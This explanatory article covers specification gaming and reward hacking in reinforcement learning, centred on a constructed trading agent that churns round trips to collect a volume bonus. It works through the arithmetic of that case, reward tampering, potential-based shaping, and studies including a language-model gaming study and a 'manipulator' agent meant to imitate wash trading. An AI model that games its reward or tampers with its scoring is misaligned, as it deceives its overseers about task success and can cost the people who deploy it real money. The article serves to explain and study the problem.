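# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning, and the case of rewards for trading volume

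## What is specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In a constructed example, a designer wants an active trading program that others in the market can readily buy from and sell to. The designer rewards the program for volume, the total amount it trades. Training then produces a program that buys and sells the same small lot all day, generating a large volume without benefiting anyone.

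### How the trading agent learns

The program in this example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical reward. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment, here the market and the scoring code. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which consists of current prices, the shares it holds, its cash and the time left before the market closes. It then takes an action: buying 100 shares, selling 100 shares or doing nothing. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which under the designer's rule is the number of shares just traded. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this rule.

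What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms discount that sum, so that a later reward counts for less than an early one. Written out, the formula that Barto gives in *Reinforcement Learning* is

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. The reason for discounting, according to Barto, is mathematical convenience: it is the simplest way to handle an agent that may go on acting for an unlimited number of steps. An agent that trades 100 shares at every step for ever has a return of 100/(1 − γ), which comes to 10,000 when γ is 0.99. An agent that sits still has a return of zero.

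None of these quantities refers to usefulness. The method assumes that a designer can express a goal as a reward, so that an agent which maximises the reward accomplishes the goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) and other textbooks call this the reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto are more cautious in their slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that a single number is "maybe not" an adequate notion of a goal, but is surprisingly flexible. They also advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. Rewarding trading volume goes against this advice, because trading a lot is part of how a useful trader does the job.

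The stated reward is the number used in training or scoring. The intended result is what the designer wanted the agent to bring about, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### The market terms

Volume, or turnover, is the total amount traded, with purchases and sales both counted as positive. A round trip is a purchase followed by an equal sale, or the reverse, which leaves the trader's holding unchanged. The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller is asking, and a trader who accepts those prices gives up half the spread on each trade. A fee is what an exchange or broker charges for a trade. A rebate is a payment from the exchange to a trader, commonly for posting an offer that someone else accepts. Price impact is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it, and it grows with the size of the order.

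The designer in the example hoped for something like a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and who earns the spread. The designer got churning instead, which is repeated trading whose only purpose is the trading itself. Whether churning is worthwhile depends on how the reward compares with the costs of a round trip. A wash trade is a trade with oneself or an accomplice, which creates recorded volume without real market risk.

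### What counts as gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) classifies an action in its language-model experiments as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The agent's churning meets both conditions.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward. An agent that traded to exploit a bug in a market simulator would therefore be gaming its specification too. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward may be reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The first kind calls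 for a new reward and the second for a repaired environment, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment together make up the task.

Victoria Krakovna, who began a public list of examples in April 2018, restricts the term to behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. An agent that trades with real customers but pays too much for every share would therefore not count. The restriction leaves a good deal to judgement, and Krakovna herself called the category somewhat vague.

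Some of that vagueness is probably unavoidable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo startled experts with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues put that move on the same spectrum as the degenerate tricks, and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Both are unexpected solutions that score well, and they differ only in whether they do what the designer wanted. If the designer of the trading agent had only wanted to find out whether a learning algorithm could discover a high-volume policy, the same all-day loop would have been a success.

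Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, use "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for exploitation during training, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluation function, including after training.

### Neighbouring problems

Goodhart's law is older and broader than specification gaming. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a sentence that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An agent gaming a measure is one way to break the link between the measure and what it stood for, but there are others. For example, if a firm promotes the ten traders with the highest volume out of a thousand, luck will have helped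 put them at the top, so they will probably be less able than their figures suggested even if nobody gamed the measure.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, either on the reward function or on the information that reaches it. The paper explicitly excludes "gaming" a reward function. In the trading case, an agent would be tampering if it rewrote the code that counts the shares or fed that code false trade reports. The churning agent does neither, and the count of the shares it trades is correct. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Tampering becomes possible when that assumption fails.

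The literature is inconsistent about whether tampering counts as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote the tampering paper, list avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, which makes it part of the larger problem. The narrower usage, which excludes tampering, seems more helpful for a designer, since protecting the share counter from tampering does nothing to stop churning.

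In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is specified correctly but the agent learns a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it just as capably, despite receiving negative reward.

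In a trading example of goal misgeneralisation, the reward counts only trades with genuine customers, who always arrive when prices are moving in the training data. The agent may learn to trade whenever prices move, and if prices later move without customers arriving, it will keep trading but earn no reward. This drop in the stated reward once conditions change distinguishes the problem from specification gaming, in which the stated reward is high even though the intended result is poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the specification as incorrect in gaming, whereas in misgeneralisation it may be underspecified, meaning that several goals fit the training data and lead to different behaviour only on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system.

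An agent can also simply fail to learn. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. A trading agent that places orders at random, or never places any, has also failed to learn, so it has no competence that a bad specification could misdirect.

### Where the meaning gets lost

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a common description of specification gaming as the difference between "what we say" and "what we mean". This description omits a step for conventional reinforcement learning agents, which receive a number as their reward instead of verbal instructions. Designers can therefore lose some of their intended meaning both when they put the goal into words and when they turn those words into a number.

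A designer who rewards trading volume wanted a trader that is present when others want to trade and offers fair prices. Such traders tend to have high volume, so the designer chose volume as the reward, but that reward leaves out the availability and fair prices that produce the volume. The same problem occurs when people set goals for other people. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, gives the example of senior managers who want staff to understand a subject. They order everyone to attend a yearly training session, which the staff attend but mostly ignore.

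Then somebody has to turn the word "volume" into code. The shortest version adds up the absolute size of every trade:

reward at step t = |qₜ|

where qₜ is the number of shares traded at that step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. A person who heard the word "volume" would bring along some sense of what it was for, namely trades with other people who had reasons of their own to trade. The formula contains none of this. It scores a round trip of 100 shares as 200, although the holding ends where it began. It makes no distinction between a customer and an accomplice, and it has no term for fees. The designer may never have decided any of these points. Wrong assumptions of this kind, Krakovna and colleagues suggest, are mostly details that never occurred to the designer at all.

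Rudner and Toner treat the two losses as one. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds into the system), and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). Splitting the designer's step in two is useful because it shows why it is wrong to say that the agent "interpreted the instruction literally". The agent interpreted no instruction, and if anyone was literal, it was the designer, who turned a word with a lot of understood context into a sum of absolute values.

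Agents built on language models, by contrast, take their tasks in ordinary language, and could in principle infer from the wording some of what the designer left out. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the models they tested still gamed most of the eight settings.

### Fault and intent

One objection to the idea of specification gaming is that the agent did what it was told, so the fault is the designer's and "gaming" is an unfair name. The objection is largely right about fault, and researchers who use the term say much the same. Krakovna and colleagues attribute these behaviours to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Dharna and colleagues write that some game-playing agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable" and were simply maximising the feedback they got.

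Even if the designer is entirely to blame, the trader is still useless, and the damage can grow as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. A weak learner rewarded for volume might trade with real customers often enough to look acceptable, while a stronger one finds the loop.

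Whether behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on how it compares with the specification and the intended result, not on what goes on inside the agent. The agent need not be cunning, although the words "gaming", "hack" and "cheat" suggest that it is. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter. The dolphin began hiding litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish. One can describe that behaviour exactly, and redesign the reward, without a theory of the dolphin's motives. Similarly, under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model's behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the model does not represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

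*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, but it applies "knowing" to the training process as well as the system, so a flawed reward function is enough to qualify. By that standard, a churning agent whose trades did harm would count as knowing about it, though a prosecutor would mean much more by the word when applying it to a human trader.

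## Why does a reward for trading volume lead to many small trades?

In the constructed example so far, the agent traded in fixed lots of 100 shares and trading cost it nothing. Now suppose that it also chooses the size of each trade, and that the designer subtracts the cost of trading from its score. Simple arithmetic then shows why the agent trades at every opportunity and keeps each trade small. The prices are invented to keep the sums easy, and no real agent produced the results.

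### The break-even condition

The agent trades v shares and receives a bonus of b for each one, so the trade earns b·v. It pays a fee and half the spread on each share. Call the two together c, which makes the cost c·v. Price impact comes on top. A large order uses up the best offers and has to accept worse ones, so the cost per share rises with the size of the order. If each share in the order adds k to the price of all of them, every one of the v shares costs an extra k·v and the whole order costs an extra k·v². The score for the trade is therefore

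score = (b − c)·v − k·v²

The squared term is common in models of trading. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses it in a version of the Almgren–Chriss model, a standard description of how a trader's own orders move prices. In that version, the trader pays the last market price plus a constant times the size of the trade, so the extra cost over a day is the constant times the sum of the squared trades. The simulated broker in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) also pays an execution cost proportional to the square of its trading rate.

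When b is no larger than c, every trade loses and the agent does best to do nothing. When b is larger than c, a small enough trade always scores above zero, because for small v the squared term is much smaller than the other one. So churning pays whenever the bonus per share exceeds the fee plus the half-spread. Price impact plays no part in that condition, and only limits how large the trades should be. One more share brings in b − c and adds about 2k·v to the impact cost, so the score is highest where the two are equal:

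best size = (b − c)/(2k)

A trade of this size scores (b − c)²/(4k). A trade twice as large scores exactly zero, and anything larger loses.

That explains why the trades are small. To see why there are many of them, fix the total volume at V and split it into N equal trades. Each trade has an impact cost of k·(V/N)², so all N together cost

N · k · (V/N)² = k·V²/N

The bonus, the fees and the spread depend only on the total volume V, so splitting it into more trades doesn't change them. But doubling the number of trades halves the impact cost. The agent therefore saves money by spreading its volume over every available step. It also saves money by keeping the lots equal, because moving a share from a smaller lot to a larger one adds more impact cost than it removes.

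Splitting an order can save money even if the order's cost does not grow exactly with the square of its size. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large empirical literature in which the immediate impact of a trade grows less than in proportion to its size. If impact per share grew only with the square root of the order's size, for example, the cost of an order would grow as v to the power 1.5, and splitting would still save money. A fixed charge f for each order would matter more. Splitting would then save money only until the lots were down to √(f/k) shares, and churning would yield a net gain only if (b − c)²/(4k) were more than f.

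### One trading day in numbers

Suppose the bonus b is $0.05 a share, the fees and half-spread c total $0.03 a share, and the impact coefficient k is 0.0001. The agent trades once a minute for 390 minutes, the length of a normal day on the US stock market. The best lot size is 0.02/0.0002, or 100 shares. On each trade, the agent earns a $5.00 bonus, pays $3.00 in fees and half-spread, and loses $1.00 to impact, for a score of +1.00.

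Suppose the agent must also end the day with no shares. Without this rule, buying all day would give the same score as alternating between buying and selling. The agent can meet the rule by buying 100 shares in one minute and selling them in the next, for a total of 195 purchases and 195 sales. It trades 39,000 shares, collects a $1,950 bonus and loses $1,560 on the trading, so its score is +390.

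If the agent trades the same 39,000 shares in a single order, the bonus and the $1,170 in fees and spread stay the same, but the impact cost is 0.0001 × 39,000², or $152,100, and the score is −151,320. A single order would leave the agent holding shares, so a fairer comparison is one purchase of 19,500 shares and one sale of 19,500, which scores −75,270.

If the bonus is only a number inside a training program, the firm running the agent has lost $1,560 of real money, even though the program scored the day as a success.

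Small changes in the bonus have a large effect on churning. Raising the bonus by a fifth, to $0.06 a share, increases the best lot to 150, which raises volume by half and the trading loss by more than two-thirds, to about $2,630. At $0.04 the best lot is 50 and the loss is about $680. The churning stops only when the bonus falls to $0.03.

A learning algorithm should find this policy easily. In this model, any trade of fewer than 200 shares scores above zero in the minute the agent makes it, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0, for which only the next reward matters, has a reason to trade. Making money from price movements is harder to learn because the agent has to buy and then wait to see whether the price rises. If the score includes gains and losses from price movements, they add noise to the churning agent's results, since the agent holds 100 shares for a minute at a time. If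 prices have no predictable direction, these gains and losses average out and the best policy stays the same.

### Paying by the share, by the trade or for reaching a target

"Reward trading activity" could mean several different formulas, and they lead to different behaviour. The day above used a payment per share. Suppose instead that the designer pays $0.10 for each trade, whatever its size. The score for one trade is then

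0.10 − 0.03·v − 0.0001·v²

which falls with every extra share. The best lot is one share, for a score of about +0.07. Two or three shares still come out ahead and four do not. A trade of 100 shares, the best choice under the payment per share, now scores −3.90. An agent paid by the trade still trades every minute, but the day's volume is 390 shares instead of 39,000.

The designer could instead set a target, such as a prize of $2,000 for trading 39,000 shares in a day. Under the formula k·V²/N, the cheapest way to reach it is to trade 100 shares in each of the 390 minutes and then stop. If the prize were below $1,560, the cost of those trades, the agent would do best not to trade at all.

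| What the designer pays for | Best lot | Shares traded in the day | Bonus | Trading loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 per share | 100 | 39,000 | $1,950 | $1,560 | +390 |
| $0.10 per trade | 1 | 390 | $39 | $11.74 | +27.26 |
| $2,000 for reaching 39,000 shares | 100 | 39,000 | $2,000 | $1,560 | +440 |

The row for the target looks much like the row for payment per share, but the two agents would act differently on a day with real business. If customers have already brought the volume to 38,000 shares with an hour to go, an agent paid by the share keeps churning at the same rate, while an agent with a target needs only 1,000 more shares to earn the whole $2,000. It can trade them over the remaining 60 minutes for about $32. If customers had brought in all 39,000 shares, it would have no reason to churn. A target therefore concentrates the empty trades on days when the agent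 would otherwise fall short.

### When a round trip costs nothing

Price impact kept the lots small in these examples. Some markets return it to the trader. An automated market maker is a program that holds reserves of two assets and quotes a price between them by formula. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, analyses the constant-product kind, in which the two reserves multiplied together must stay the same after each trade. If the pool holds x of one asset and y of the other, and a trader pays in d of the second, the first reserve drops to x′, where

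x′ · (y + d) = x · y

In an invented pool with 1,000 tokens and $100,000, the price is $100 a token. If the agent pays in $25,000, the dollar reserve rises to $125,000, so the token reserve must fall to 800, and the agent receives 200 tokens at an average price of $125. This is a large price impact, but when the agent pays the 200 tokens back in, the reserves return to 1,000 tokens and $100,000. The agent gets its $25,000 back, having traded $50,000 at no cost.

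Only a fee makes churning expensive in such a pool. If the pool charges 0.3% of each trade and the designer pays 0.5%, the round trip costs $150, earns $250 and scores +100. Without a lasting impact cost, no lot size is best, and the agent trades as much as its money allows. Aldridge proves a more general version for a pool where other traders are active and positions opened in one batch of orders close in the next. In that pool, a trader's own impact cancels out of the expected payoff from a round trip, but the fee remains.

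The cancellation depends on the price staying where the agent's purchase left it. If other traders bring the pool back to $100 before the agent sells, its 200 tokens sell for only about $16,667, a loss of $8,333. Ten separate round trips of $2,500, with the price returning to $100 before each sale, would lose about $1,190 in total, so small trades are cheaper again.

The model that Tsaknaki and colleagues use covers the cases between these two. In it, a trade has a temporary impact, which affects only that trade, and a permanent impact, which stays in the price. If the permanent impact is proportional to the size of the trade, with coefficient θ, an agent that buys and then sells recovers some of its cost because it sells at a price it has pushed up. Its impact cost per trade is (k − θ/2)·v² instead of k·v². Permanent impact therefore makes churning cheaper and the best lot larger, and when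 θ is 2k the round trip has no impact cost, as in the pool. Tsaknaki and colleagues also show that when permanent impact is not proportional to size, some round trips make money without a bonus. In such a market, empty trading might be profitable even with a bonus below c.

### Why every loop earns

Volume is a flawed reward because its formula takes the absolute value of each trade. If qₜ is the signed number of shares traded at step t, the agent's holding changes over the day by q₁ + q₂ + …, and its volume is |q₁| + |q₂| + … . Any sequence of trades that sums to zero adds to the volume without changing the holding, and the agent can repeat it for as long as the market is open.

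Aldridge's paper includes a volume bonus of this form, added on purpose to imitate front-running and wash trading. The agent chooses what fraction of its money to keep invested and receives a bonus proportional to the absolute change in that fraction. It also pays a transaction cost proportional to the same absolute change, so the comparison between b and c applies here too, except that the formula divides the cost, but not the bonus, by the market's recent volatility. As a result, the same bonus can be too small to cover the cost in a quiet market and more than enough in a volatile one.

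Researchers knew that a reward could encourage an agent to go in circles long before anyone wrote about specification gaming. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so they added rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and they noted that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned reward during the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none of it while riding away.

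Klassen (2016) quotes that passage in full in a set of university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The circles were around the starting point. A 2024 copy of Krakovna's public list of cases, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, mistakenly places them around the goal, but the error is harmless because the fault in the reward is the same.

The slides simplify the case to a bicycle moving along a short row of positions. Each move scores −1, and reaching the goal at the end scores +100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then scores +2 and a move back scores −1, so going forward and back scores +1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, but it gets the reward for reaching the goal only once.

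The soccer case has the same structure. According to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a soccer robot given shaping rewards for touching the ball went up to it and vibrated against it, touching it as fast as possible. Touching the ball, like trading often, is only part of doing the job well. The evidence for this case is thinner than for the bicycle case, which was reported by the people who ran the experiment. The list cites *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a theoretical paper, and the experiments from it that Klassen describes all take place in grid worlds.

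### The reward-shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without this risk. They modeled the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the task's own reward R, so the agent trains on R + F. Ng and colleagues asked when the best policy for R + F is also the best policy for R.

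It always is if F has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, called the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. A designer might choose a potential that rises as the bicycle nears the goal. The agent then gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel along any path. Over three steps, starting from state s₀ and discounting in the usual way, they add up to

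[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. Over T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). When γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because learning algorithms seldom find the exact optimum.

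When γ is 1, the final term does not shrink, and the theorem needs extra conditions. Klassen requires that the task have an end state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward, that every policy eventually reach this state, and that the state's potential be zero. A trading day of 390 steps also needs a potential that can depend on the time. The notes *Reward Shaping* give that version, in which each step compares the new state's potential at the new time with the old state's potential at the old time.

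In Klassen's bicycle example, the fix is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to successive positions. A move forward still scores +2, but a move back now scores −4, so going forward and back scores −2 in total, the same as without shaping.

### Why a volume bonus fails the test

The trading agent can spend two minutes doing nothing, or it can buy 100 shares and sell them again. If trading costs are ignored, both options start in the same state and end in the same state. With γ = 1, a shaping reward built from a potential must therefore have the same total for both. A bonus of $0.05 a share pays nothing for the first option and $10 for the second, so it can't be built from a potential.

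A designer might try to get round this by adding a running total of the day's volume to the state. The two routes would then end in different states, and a potential of $0.05 times the running total would pay exactly $0.05 for each share traded. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the close, so the last step of the day would deduct the whole $1,950, and the agent would gain nothing by churning. An ordinary volume bonus has no such deduction, so the agent keeps what it earns by churning.

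A bonus that fails the test may still be harmless in some tasks. According to its abstract, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential form is necessary, because any other addition may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The notes *Inverse RL* state that this result assumes the transition probabilities could be anything. So for any shaping reward without a potential, there is some task in which it leads the agent to a worse policy, but that may not be the designer's task. For a single known task, more additions can be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each task.

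In the trading example, a bonus too small to cause churning can still change the best policy. Suppose b is $0.02 and c stays at $0.03. The bonus is still not potential-based, but a round trip loses at least a cent for every share traded, so an agent with no other reason to trade does best not to trade, as it would without the bonus. Now suppose the agent can also trade on price movements, with an expected gain of $0.015 a share before costs on each trade. Without the bonus, it should refuse these trades, since they lose $0.015 a share after costs. With the bonus, they score +0.005 a share before impact, so the agent takes small ones, and the firm loses money on them on average.

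The theorem also assumes that the reward R already describes what the designer wants and that F is added only to make learning easier. This is true of the bicycle, where reaching the goal was the real task, but often not of the volume bonus. If the base reward is trading profit and the bonus is there to make the agent available to customers, the designer wants the bonus to change the best policy. A shaping reward that passes the test can't do that, so availability to customers has to be part of R itself.

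A safe shaping reward also does not guarantee faster learning. Ng and colleagues report large reductions in learning time from well-chosen potentials. One test used a grid where each move earns a reward of -1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, with the potential based on the remaining distance to the goal. Wong and Campajola trained a trading agent in a simulated market game whose best strategy they could calculate, and found that potential-based shaping brought no reliable improvement. The part of the agent that estimates future reward could not reliably distinguish slightly better actions from slightly worse ones. A learner does not have this difficulty with the volume bonus, since a 100-share trade scores +1.00 and doing nothing scores zero.

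## What have trading agents done when volume was rewarded, or ignored?

There appears to be no published case of somebody accidentally training an agent to churn, even though churning is very easy to learn. The 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has about sixty entries, mostly from simulated robots and video games, and none involves financial trading. Contributors may have added one since.

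For now, the accidental churning agent is a constructed example, but the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it never happens. A trading firm has little reason to publicise such a mistake, and a researcher who saw an agent buying and selling the same lot all day would probably correct the reward without publishing anything about it.

The closest thing to a report of accidental reward gaming is a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user named Jack suspected it in trading agents trained with three different algorithms. The agents learned to sell first and then keep buying, and they ended with a profit "slightly shy of 1", which seems to mean slightly less money than they started with. Jack wondered whether the trading environment was under-specified, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. Jack doesn't mention a reward for volume. The agents may also simply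 have failed to learn, since Jack gives their profit but not how much reward they earned.

### A volume bonus added on purpose

One experiment did reward agents for turnover. To compare three kinds of trader, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) gave each its own reward instead of hand-written trading rules. The "rational arbitrageur" loses reward for volatility and turnover. The "retail herd-follower" gains reward for being invested when the price has recently risen. The "manipulator" receives the turnover bonus described earlier and discounts future rewards heavily, which favours quick trades. The designers included the bonus to imitate wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders), so any churning by the manipulator would be intended and not count as specification gaming.

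All three agents face the same task. Every hour the agent chooses to sell, hold or buy, which moves its exposure (the fraction of its money invested in a cryptocurrency) down by a half, not at all, or up by a half. Exposure can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the agent cannot bet on a fall. The base reward is

base reward = (e·R − c·|Δe|)/(σ + ε) − λ·e

where e is the exposure after the trade, R is the return over the next hour, c is the transaction cost, |Δe| is the absolute change in exposure, σ is recent volatility and ε is a small constant. The last term, a penalty for being invested, applies only when the market is crashing. The manipulator's reward adds κ·|Δe|, where κ sets the size of the bonus.

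The agent has fewer ways to vary its trading in this task than in the 390-minute trading day. It cannot choose the size of its trades, and they do not move the price, so it has no reason to split them. It can only trade more or less often. Because exposure stops at 0 and 1, it can buy at most twice before it has to sell, so it must make round trips to collect the bonus every hour. It can trade at most half its money an hour, or twelve times its money in a day.

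Aldridge and colleagues trained each kind of agent with two algorithms. The first, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The second, REINFORCE, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, making an action more likely when the rewards that follow are better than a second network predicted. The data were hourly prices for the cryptocurrencies AAVE, Ethereum Classic (ETC) and SUI from 6 March 2024 to 23 February 2026. About half the hourly records showed zero volume even though prices had moved, so the researchers treated the volume figures as unreliable. This doesn't affect the bonus, which depends only on the agent's own trades.

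The evidence is weak. According to the methods section, the researchers trained each configuration with five random seeds and averaged the results, but according to the results section, they ran each configuration once and judged the outcome by looking at charts, which covered about 1,750 hours for each asset. Training can turn out differently from one seed to the next, so some of the differences between the agents may be due to luck. Aldridge and colleagues call the findings motivating evidence, not formal tests.

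On those charts, the manipulators had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but those periods lasted longest. Their risk-adjusted returns rose sharply under favourable conditions and then fell just as sharply. Because the agents did not affect prices, these findings cover only the strategies' own returns, not the effect manipulators would have on a market. The paper also omits the value of κ and the number of trades, so readers cannot tell how much the manipulators churned.

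### When the bonus covers the cost

As noted earlier, this bonus can cover the cost of trading in a volatile market but not in a quiet one. Aldridge and colleagues do not say where the line falls, but their formula yields a prediction. Ignoring the small constant, a change in exposure earns κ per unit and costs c/σ, so churning should pay when

σ > c/κ

If c is 0.1% and κ is 0.1, both invented values, the threshold is a volatility of 1% an hour. AAVE's volatility, measured over the previous 24 hours, had a median of 0.85%. At that median, moving half the agent's money earns a bonus of 0.05 but incurs a trading cost of 0.059, so the trade lowers the reward. At the 1.75% or more seen in one hour out of twenty, the cost is 0.029 or less, and the same trade raises the reward. With c unchanged, churning would raise the reward in about 95% of hours or more for all three assets if κ were 0.31, and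 in fewer than 5% if κ were 0.05.

However, the crash penalty reduces the agent's reward if it is invested during a crash, when volatility is also likely to be high. A round trip at such a time increases the reward only if the bonus exceeds the penalty and transaction cost combined.

The researchers also used a method called SHAP to estimate which inputs most influenced each agent's choices. For the manipulator, the top three were short-term volatility, time of day and current position. This fits the prediction reasonably well, because volatility determines whether a trade pays, and position determines which trades are possible, since a fully invested agent can only sell. Volatility was not in the top three for either of the other two kinds of agent.

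I would not put much weight on the match, however.

The rational agent's reward specifically penalized volatility, yet volatility was not among its top three inputs, so the rankings do not follow the reward formulas closely. The rankings also measure how strongly an input affects the agent's choices but not in which direction, so they would look the same whether the manipulator traded more or less in volatile hours. Plotting the manipulator's trades against volatility would show the direction, and if the prediction is right, trading should jump near c/κ.

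### Turnover as a warning sign

A churning agent has high turnover. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators look for abnormal turnover and repetitive order patterns, but they oppose a uniform limit on turnover. In the later theoretical paper, Aldridge proves that such a limit cannot distinguish a market that traders are stabilising from one they are destabilising.

The proof compares two markets with the same turnover and the same distribution of returns in any single period. In the first, traders follow the last price move, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. In the second, they do the opposite. Runs of falling prices last much longer in the first market. They average 6.3 periods, compared with 1.2 in the second, when the traders' effect on the price equals one standard deviation of the effect of news.

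A supervisor can tell the markets apart from the order of the returns, by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. In the first market, a rise tends to follow a rise. By Aldridge's bound, 27 observations are enough to identify the market with at most a 5% chance of error when the push is as large as the news. When the push is a tenth as large, the bound rises to about 2,700.

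Turnover is also a poor guide to whether trades are empty, which is a separate question from whether they steady prices. A market maker buys and sells roughly equal amounts all day and tries to keep its holding small, so its turnover can look just like a churning agent's. But the market maker earns the spread, while the churning agent pays it. Similarly, in Aldridge's model, trading against the crowd loses money for traders who pay to trade but can be profitable for market makers, who are paid to do it.

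### Agents that stop trading

When the reward takes no account of volume, an agent may learn to do nothing. Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, built a fast simulator that replays real orders, and used it with a year of Amazon share orders, about 400 million. They trained two agents in it at the same time, a market maker and an agent that had to buy or sell a fixed number of shares before each episode ended.

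In one version, the market maker had eight options at each step, including not trading, which it learned to choose most of the time. Otherwise it used only two of the other seven, which offered an attractive price on one side of the market and a distant one on the other. Mohl and colleagues blame the rewards, which are "not normalised by traded volume", so never trading seems to be the best policy because it guarantees no losses.

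None of their market makers made a net profit. They lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest possible price change). The researchers suspect that the simulator made profit harder, because it cancelled the agent's unfilled orders at every step and the agent lost its place in the queue. A version that had to post orders at every step did much worse. The learned policy still beat a standard formula for setting a market maker's prices, but that formula must have lost more, and an agent can do well against a losing benchmark by hardly trading.

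Dividing the reward by volume might not solve the problem. If the average trade loses money, profit per share is also negative, and not trading still looks better. If some trades are profitable, an agent scored on profit per share might make one very good trade and then stop.

One of the rewards in these experiments also discourages trading, though less obviously. It comes from earlier work by Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani, and it reduces the agent's gains from holding shares but counts its losses in full, to stop a market maker from betting on price movements. Suppose the agent holds 10 shares and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by a cent. An ordinary profit reward averages zero. If the reward excludes the gain entirely, the average is a loss of 5 cents, so the agent has to earn more than half a cent a share from the spread to make holding them worthwhile. Mohl and colleagues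 also tried a penalty that grew with the square of the holding, and the agent traded even less.

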